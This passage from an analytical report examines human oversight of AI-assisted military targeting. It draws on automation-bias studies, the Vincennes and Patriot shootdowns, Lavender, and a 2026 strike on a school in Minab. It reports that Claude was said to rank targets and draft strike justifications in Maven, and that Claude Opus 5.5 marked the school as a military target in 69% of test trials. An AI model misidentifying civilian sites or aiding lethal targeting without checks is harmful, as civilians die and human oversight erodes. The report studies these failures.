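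Two other military studies found less deference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army research paper, reports experiments in which people decided whether to shoot, with or without software that interprets images. In simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes, the software had no significant influence, good or bad. This fits the behaviour of Holbrook's more confident participants. It is less reassuring about an operator who needs the software because the video from a munition ten kilometres away is grainy.

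In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot blindly. But these are self-reports, and few people who defer too much to a machine would describe themselves that way. An operator may also distrust a robot's morals and still believe it when it mistakes a truck for a launcher.

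### Do people feel less responsible?

Operators who feel responsible for a strike may check it more carefully, though their legal duties do not depend on how they feel. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that software can act as a "moral buffer" that distances users from the harm their decisions cause.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), officer cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI system and with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, the system's advice influenced their decisions. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either system than when they worked without AI.

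The cadets' implicit sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, rose in the morally difficult cases. Psychologists can measure this feeling indirectly because, as *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains, people perceive the time between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than the time between an involuntary movement and the same result. The two findings about the cadets are compatible because one compares difficult cases with easy ones and the other compares working with and without AI. An operator can strongly feel that they caused an explosion and still believe that the software shares the responsibility.

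Military life may affect this sense of agency. According to *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians had a weaker sense of agency when an experimenter told them what to do than when they chose freely. Junior cadets showed no reliable difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. Junior operators may therefore feel less responsible than experiments on civilians suggest, even before a machine is involved.

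The experiment closest to supervising an autonomous machine used a simulated delivery drone, not a weapon. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 civilians monitor the drone, which flew by itself and handed over control in emergencies. On each of ten flights, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions, but an AI system blocked those it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one.

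People who had only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also decided faster and made better decisions, because the system left the correct action available on every flight except the last, when every action led to a crash. Having two actions instead of six did not significantly reduce the responsibility people felt or improve their decisions.

Faas and colleagues suggest that designers may be tempted to add a useless alternative so that users feel they have a choice. A targeting display could offer "attack now" and "attack in ten seconds", and the operator might feel fully responsible without having any say over the target. Feeling responsible therefore doesn't prove that an operator had control. The absence of that feeling is more informative, because operators who say a strike was not really their decision may be right.

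### Which remedies work?

Experience makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

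The participants were professionals doing their own job, which makes the result more worrying for armed forces than those of experiments on civilians using photographs and symbols. Ten good suggestions were enough to make them trust bad ones, and a targeting system might easily perform well in ten exercises before it meets an unfamiliar kind of lorry. But the study used hospital images, and its error rate of twelve in forty may be much higher than that of a system in service.

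Better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Unreliable software is still not preferable, since good software passes fewer errors to the operator. But a commander cannot assume that the software and the operator err independently and multiply the software's low error rate by that of an alert human.

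One remedy is to tell people how often the machine is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a non-military experiment in which one group learned an AI system's error rate, another learned the percentage of its recommendations that were correct, and a third learned neither. People warned about errors were less likely to adopt the system's bias. Armed forces could easily test such a warning on a targeting display, since "wrong in 5% of cases" contains the same information as "right in 95%". The error rate for the terrain and vehicles in that day's search area would be more useful to an operator than an overall average.

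Another idea is to make people think before they see the machine's advice, or to show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues recommend such measures because an experiment about planning healthy meals found that they reduced overtrust. But participants in their own study had to answer first, with no time limit, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. A forced delay probably helps only if the operator can use it to learn something, for example by looking at the target from a second camera, because more time with the same blurred picture will mostly add doubt.

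Explaining a machine's output to its users has mixed results. According to Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs push users to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a display that highlights the gun barrel on a supposed tank may persuade an operator who would otherwise have noticed that the barrel is a drainpipe. Asking the operator to find the barrel before the display highlights it would be a better check.

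None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people also changed their answers in response to a human analyst, so a second officer who sees that the software and a colleague agree may simply approve their answer. The second officer would need to judge the original images before seeing either answer for the check to be independent, and many attacks do not allow time for this.

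*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly telling existing users when an upgrade changes them. If an orange outline meant "unconfirmed" in last year's software and means "confirmed" in this year's, an experienced operator is more likely to misread it than a new one.

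### Is a power to refuse good evidence of control?

Participants in nearly all these experiments could refuse. They could overrule Holbrook's robot without penalty, but most didn't. In the drone task of Faas and colleagues, people rejected all available actions in less than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection did nothing to save the drone. Refusing to approve a strike is usually more useful, because the target survives for the moment. But refusal is of little use when a missile is approaching the ship, or when a commander treats each refusal as a failure.

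The number of refusals doesn't show how well an operator catches mistakes either. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. One operator refuses 20 of the wrong ones and 95 good ones, making 115 refusals. A second operator ignores the pictures and refuses 115 proposals at random, which stops about six wrong strikes on average (50 × 0.115). Both have the same power to refuse and the same refusal rate, but the first stops more than three times as many wrong strikes, so an army that reports only the refusal rate cannot tell them apart.

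A better test is to insert known errors into realistic exercises without warning the operators, then compare how often they refuse wrong targets with how often they refuse right ones. If the weapon acts by itself, the test must include some errors that operators are not asked to approve. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because their participants always received advice before they could reconsider. A sailor watching a gun in automatic mode gets no such prompt and has to notice a wrong track unaided.

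Nobody knows how well the published error rates would apply to that sailor. Real crews know their equipment better than students do, and knowing that people may die could make them more careful. Fear and fatigue could also make them worse. A commander can rely on an operator to catch mistakes only if the operator has the formal power to refuse, but that power is weak evidence that the operator will catch them. If a crew misses most of the inserted errors, the commander should plan the attack as if the operator had no veto and rely on a smaller area, a narrower target profile or a different weapon.

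## What happened to human control in accidents and in war?

Experiments on students and cadets do not show how trained crews behave when a wrong answer kills people. Official investigators have examined that question in two sets of accidents in which air-defence systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. For recent wars, the evidence comes mostly from journalists and unnamed officials. The two systems they describe most fully, Israel's Lavender and the American Maven, are decision-support systems that propose targets to people, not autonomous weapons. There is much less public evidence about weapons that find their own targets.

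### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, had tracked the airliner since shortly after take-off. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis worked as designed and its sensor data were accurate. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to, and they decided that the airliner was an F-14 fighter.

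The mistake began with a transponder code, which an aircraft sends in reply to a radio query. Cox (2018) explains in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, that the ship picked up a military code, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was both an air base and a civilian airport. An operator attributed the code to the aircraft taking off. This was an easy mistake to make because the equipment kept listening at the distance of the airport until someone adjusted it by hand to follow the aircraft. The ship's Aegis system also received the airliner's civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both military and civilian codes. The officer in charge of air defence had a sailor check the flight schedule. The sailor found no match because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

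The crew then told the captain, William Rogers, that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own radar showed it climbing. The official investigation never explained this. Cox attributes it partly to the ship's computer system, Aegis. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then matched it with a track from another American ship, USS Sides, and adopted that ship's number, 4131. It gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. On this account, the computer had reassigned the number while the captain was still using it, so the usual summary, that the crew misread correct data, is a little unfair to them.

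Rogers could have held his fire, since Aegis did not fire by itself. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the combat centre questioned the F-14 label. On the Sides, Commander David Carlson noticed that the contact was climbing steadily and giving off none of a fighter's electronic signals, and he concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on, because he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

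The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. Between the first report of a descent and his decision, 20 to 30 seconds passed. The ship had sent ten warnings on distress frequencies but none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was busy for much of the flight.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information and time he had. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the findings that the crew's errors had probably not changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe meant to defend the crew, but his argument has a worrying implication for control over the weapon.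 If he was right, even a crew that read every display correctly might have shot down the airliner, because the procedures treated an unknown aircraft as an enemy until it proved otherwise.

Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Cox adds that the published report at first left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. Some other captains on the scene thought that Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency.

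The leaked findings blamed men rather than machines, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, but the men suffered few consequences. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, and faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain. The defence secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, and Rogers later received a medal. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Crowe also recommended better displays, including one that would show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

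### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to detect and classify objects in the air. It can wait for its crew to approve a launch or, in automatic mode, fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile coming at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because of a power failure on board. They also had a limited view of other air traffic, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

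A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria were too broad for the missiles that Iraq might have used. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, although people who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait.

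On 2 April another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after mistaking his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how this happened in his book *Army of None* (2018). The officers saw a missile on their screens and ordered the launchers to be made ready, but had not yet decided to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officers had the authority to stop the launch and some time to do so, but they did not realise that their order would start it.

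The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software, and it called for more human oversight. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The software may therefore kill a friendly pilot before the war is over even if a crew using it has never seen it make a mistake. No court convicted anyone for either shootdown.

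### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it reportedly marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

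According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then allowed wide use of Lavender's lists. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

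Checking whether the target is male can catch some mistakes, such as when a militant has passed his phone to his wife, but not others that the officers described, such as targeting civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, or men who shared a militant's name. The officers also said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Proportionality requires an assessment of each particular attack, and a fixed allowance replaces that assessment. Unlike the crew of a Patriot battery, the reviewers did not have to work at this pace because of an incoming missile.

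The army denied the central claims. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

These two accounts differ more on how people used the software than on what it did. Both descriptions could fit a database that combines sources and produces a list. Access logs might show whether an analyst spent 20 seconds or two hours on a name, but neither side published any. The officers spoke anonymously, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one person's experience, so it shouldn't be treated as an average for the whole army. The investigation did not name anyone the army had disciplined for attacking a person Lavender had wrongly marked.

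### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no final death toll. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation say American forces carried out the strike.

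US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, prepared its targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Maven as a decision-support program that helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. It combines more than 150 kinds of data. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The school site was entered into Maven under an old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that nothing in the public reporting shows that software decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the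 head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to strike.

People could have seen that the label was wrong. The building had once stood inside a military compound, but satellite images show that walls and separate entrances separated it from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* notes that the warning therefore never reached the people who prepared the strike.

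The officials also told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop their own understanding of what the tools do. If these accounts are accurate, some staff relied on the software for a check that its maker had never promised. They made an error of omission, as defined in the laboratory studies, because they took the lack of an alarm as a sign that all was well.

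No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, though one might have asked what else was on it. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have exposed the mistake. The Pentagon had cut its teams for this work by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This pace does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had worked on the first day's targets before the war began. But the order for such a large opening attack left less time to finalise them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing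 targets is now "exceedingly small".

The analyst's note was nearly seven years old by the day of the strike, so a longer final review would have helped only if somebody had used the time to look at a recent image or search the other system. A Tomahawk can be retargeted in flight, but that doesn't prevent a mistaken strike unless somebody doubts the original target.

#### Two investigations

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March 2026. Officials say it has been nearly complete for several months, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Public knowledge comes from people who spoke anonymously and could share only some details. They describe an accumulation of small failures (outdated intelligence, missed warnings, compressed planning and too much reliance on Maven) rather than a single disastrous decision.

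The only official findings in public come from the United Nations. On 17 September 2026 its fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack that amounted to a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not missed the compound next door. They also found that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. In their view this went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. (Whether recklessness is enough to convict a person is a matter for the next section.)

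The mission's account differs from the Pentagon officials'. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the experts found the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials describe an old label that nobody had corrected. Both could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more believable if the database already listed the building as military. The difference matters for responsibility because, if the old label was the only cause, the main failure was in maintaining the data, whereas a fresh report about a commander would have given someone a specific reason to look at the building before the attack.

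The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As reported, neither explained how the target was verified.

#### Was the AI to blame?

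Former military officials cited by Military Times blamed humans, because people had supplied the stale data. The error did start there, but when a tool lets staff process a thousand targets quickly, a wrong entry can also get through quickly, and staff may have checked less because they expected Maven to catch such entries. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error.

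Better software might have helped. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these had already caught some anomalies. But general-purpose AI models can make the same mistake even with good images. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes tests in which Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave several models public satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. The wall around the school was visible in the photographs, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model tested.

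The tests do not show that any of these models played a part in the strike. They also measured how models respond when asked for targets, a request that itself encourages them to find some. A model asked to give reasons why a proposed target might be civilian could perform much better, and that task is closer to the check that was missing in February.

Nobody has publicly answered for the strike. CNN reported that the Pentagon had put off a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to the defence secretary told staff that the main report would stay unpublished at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon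 to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would not apply while officials kept the investigation formally open.

### Weapons that find their own targets

A drone is an autonomous weapon if its software picks the target vehicle itself, but not if it only homes on a vehicle that the pilot has marked. The two look the same in a video of the drone's last ten seconds, so outsiders usually can't tell which happened without the drone's settings or a record of when it locked on.

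The first widely reported claim that a weapon had selected its own target came from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel listed the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, among the weapons involved, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in any particular attack, or that it had killed anyone, although many headlines reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The report is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but it does little to establish how anyone used it.

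In Ukraine, the "last mile" modules that take over when jamming cuts the pilot's link are meant to home in on a target the pilot has already chosen. There are also claims that drones on both sides can select their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out some attacks without a human operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could use AI to search for and select targets. The first claim comes from a company selling the drone, and the second from a government describing its enemy's weapon. Examining captured drones can show that they carry a powerful computer and a camera, but much more evidence is needed to show what they did in a given attack.

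Investigators have also described a Russian drone that apparently picked its own target at a Ukrainian petrol station. If they are right, the legal assessment depends on which target profile the crew loaded before launch. A crew that loaded a profile for fuel lorries along a civilian road would have made a different mistake from one whose drone confused a petrol pump with an armoured vehicle. The public record does not show whether anyone could have called the drone off, or how long they would have had to do so.

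Some manufacturers see little advantage for now in letting weapons select their own targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This figure measures missed targets, not how often the software selects something civilian. Commercial and military pressure to find more camouflaged vehicles could lead developers to accept looser matches, which would increase strikes on civilian vehicles.

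RTÉ mentions American experiments in Ukraine with autonomous weapons on jet skis and flying drones, but doesn't say whether any chose a target. Human Rights Watch and two other campaign groups warned in November 2026 that reports of testing and deployment were growing, but didn't describe particular cases. Weapons have very probably selected their own targets in Ukraine, given how many drones both sides use and how little extra software this takes. But nobody has published a case in enough detail to judge what the crew knew and what they could have stopped.

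### The missing fact was usually somewhere else

In the best-documented cases, someone could have prevented the attack but did not know that they should. Someone else often had the information they needed. Carlson had correctly identified the airliner from another ship, Allied air controllers knew that British aircraft were returning to Kuwait, and an analyst had noticed the changes at Minab. The people who could have stopped the attacks had a label instead, such as "F-14", "anti-radiation missile" or "Revolutionary Guard facility", and no one was specifically assigned to try to disprove it.

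Lack of time explains only some of these cases. The Patriot crew had about a minute and Rogers had less than five, and both believed they could die if they waited. The planners who put the school on the list faced no such threat. A rule guaranteeing operators a minimum time for review would have been impossible to follow in the Patriot's case. In Minab, it would have achieved little unless planners were also required to consult newer information.

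The record is also badly skewed toward accidents that drew attention. The United States and Britain investigated the Patriot shootdowns thoroughly because the victims were their own airmen, and the shootdown of an airliner with 290 people on board was bound to make the news. A mistaken strike on a farm lorry in a war zone may lead to no inquiry. Cases in which an operator stopped a mistaken attack are even harder to find, because they leave no wreckage and usually no report. Nobody can therefore use these cases to calculate how often human control works.

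Armed forces could collect much of the missing evidence themselves. Lewis considers checking the results of operations afterwards more important than settling whether a human or a machine makes the decision. For each strike, armed forces would need to record what the software proposed, what the operator saw, how long the review took and what the missile actually hit. Maven and similar systems already run on computers that could store most of this. For a small drone that destroys itself on impact, the crew would have to save its settings before launch.

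## Can an operator or commander be convicted when the machine kills civilians?

Courts can convict anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, just as they could if the weapon were a rifle. The difficult cases involve people who took a risk, failed to check something, or saw the weapon making a mistake and didn't stop it. Judges have had little chance to consider these cases. Marta Bo noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that no one had yet been prosecuted for war crimes over autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

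### When a breach is also a crime

Only serious violations of IHL are war crimes. As Bo (2022) points out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, neither AP I nor the Rome Statute makes it a crime to neglect precautions such as verifying a target or suspending an attack. A commander who launches a munition over a road without checking the traffic breaches Article 57 of AP I, but a court can convict the commander of a war crime only if the attack also meets the definition of one. Bo and colleagues add that the failure to check can help prove that the commander meant to hit civilians.

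Two crimes in the Rome Statute correspond to distinction and proportionality. The first, Article 8(2)(b)(i), covers intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, the prosecution must prove that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its object, and that the accused intended them to be. According to a ruling quoted by Case Matrix Network, an online legal library, the crime is complete once someone launches the attack, so the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone died.

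Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated. The proportionality rule in AP I contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", so some attacks that violate the rule do not meet the definition of the crime. The crime also requires the commander to know that the excessive harm will occur, whereas the rule also covers harm that is only expected. Under AP I, a commander who sees a one-in-ten chance that a missile launcher is beside a filling station must take that risk into account. To be convicted, the commander must have known that the excessive harm would occur, for example because live video showed the launcher beside the pumps.

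Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the Statute's general mental standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Scholars dispute whether "intentionally" in Article 8 means the same thing or sets its own standard.

AP I instead uses the word "wilfully". Under Article 85, an attack on civilians is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if someone commits it wilfully and it causes death or serious injury. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A reckless person foresees that an act may cause forbidden harm and takes that unjustified risk anyway, while a negligent person fails to foresee harm they should have foreseen. For disproportionate attacks,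 AP I also requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive, so the tribunal's reading matters most for attacks on civilians.

### One search, five states of mind

An operator launches the munition from the earlier example, which spends an hour searching a road for missile launchers and has about a 45% chance of attacking at least one civilian lorry by mistake. The munition destroys a lorry and kills its driver. Whether a court can convict the operator of attacking civilians depends on what the operator was thinking at launch.

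| The operator's state of mind | Rome Statute | AP I, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | Typical national or military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants civilians hit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is practically certain that some will be hit | Yes, on the usual reading | Yes | Yes |
| Knows of a serious risk and accepts it | Probably not | Yes | Often, as a war crime or a form of unlawful killing |
| Should have known of the risk | No | No | Sometimes, usually for a lesser offence or a breach of discipline |
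| Could not have known | No | No | No |

An operator who wants to hit civilians might choose this munition because it confuses lorries with launchers. The 45% chance of success is no defence, just as a sniper who shoots at a child from a great distance is no less guilty for expecting to miss. But the munition's errors make it easier for the operator to claim falsely to have been hunting launchers. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, warns that unpredictable software can make it harder to prove the mental element even when someone uses it with criminal intent.

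Practical certainty requires a more extreme example. If 200 lorries used the road during the search instead of thirty, the chance of at least one wrong match would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. According to Bo and colleagues, both "intentionally" and "wilfully" cover a user who is practically certain that the attack will kill or injure civilians. That would include an operator who had this certainty but said that the launchers were the object of the attack and the lorries an unwanted side effect.

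Under the tribunal's reading of "wilfully", an operator who knows about the 45% risk and accepts it has acted recklessly and can be convicted. The International Criminal Court (ICC) would probably acquit the same operator. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC refused to extend liability to foreseeable or accepted risks in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Knowing of a 45% chance falls far short of knowing that something will happen in the ordinary course of events.

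This difference also affects the strike on the school in Minab. The UN experts who called it a war crime found that the United States had acted recklessly. Recklessness fits the tribunal's standard but would probably not be enough to convict an individual under the Rome Statute. The United States has not joined the Statute, so any trial of American personnel would most likely be in an American court.

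An operator who never asked about the munition's error rate was negligent. Negligence is not enough for either of the two Rome Statute crimes, although the *Elements of Crimes* accepts it elsewhere. For example, a person who recruits a child under 15 is guilty if they "should have known" the child's age. If the wrong match came from a hidden fault that careful testing had missed, the operator could not have known about it and has committed no crime.

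### National courts

National laws fill part of the gap. Courts in much of continental Europe use *dolus eventualis*, which covers people who foresee a likely result and accept it. Common-law countries use recklessness. Both can cover an operator who knows the 45% figure and is indifferent to it. They may lead to different results for an operator who knows the figure but sincerely trusts that the munition will find a launcher first. Taking that unjustified risk can be reckless, but the operator did not accept the driver's death, as *dolus eventualis* requires.

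Negligence is usually a crime only where a law expressly makes it one. Bo and colleagues report that some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, while others treat carelessness in an attack as an administrative or disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could also apply. Soldiers are immune from such charges for lawful acts of war, so a prosecutor must first show that the attack violated IHL.

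Whether an officer is prosecuted can depend on what he believed at the time. In September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike, which killed many civilians, on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in April 2010 because they accepted that he had believed only insurgents were there. If Klein had relied on software that labelled everyone around the tankers as fighters, his defence would have been much the same, but the prosecutors would also have had to ask whether he had reason to doubt the label.

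### Attacks without a proper aim

The crime of attacking civilians is a poor fit for the typical failure of an autonomous weapon. An operator who launches a munition that cannot tell lorries from launchers usually has not aimed at civilians. The attack is indiscriminate, but neither AP I nor the Rome Statute defines a separate crime of failing to distinguish between civilians and military targets.

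Courts have worked around this by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal did so in Galić, and the ICC did so in 2019 in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander. Bo considers this an imperfect solution, because someone who fails to aim properly has a different state of mind from someone who aims at civilians.

One mistaken strike on a civilian lorry is weak evidence of what the operator intended. If the operator has watched the munition destroy civilian lorries on four earlier missions and launches it over the same road without changing anything, a court can more easily infer that the operator knew what would happen. This inference may be easier with autonomous weapons than with soldiers, because the same software tends to repeat the same mistake.

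### How large is the gap?

Bo argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that the crime of attacking civilians would better capture the wrong if it covered people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them. But she concludes that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people perceive risks and make decisions.

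Automation bias is one reason an operator may be hard to convict. A person can be reckless only about a risk they have noticed, and an operator who trusts an on-screen box labelled "launcher" may not notice any. A more persuasive display therefore weakens the case against the person who relied on it. Bo and colleagues add that confusing interfaces and opaque software can also weaken the case, even when the charge is negligence.

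This argument is stronger for a single wrong label than for a known error rate. An operator who has read that the munition misidentifies 2% of lorries, and knows the road is busy, is aware of the risk before the display shows anything. Armed forces can therefore limit the problem by testing weapons and telling their users the results. Bo's pessimism is most justified where the operator had no such information and had to judge each target from the screen.

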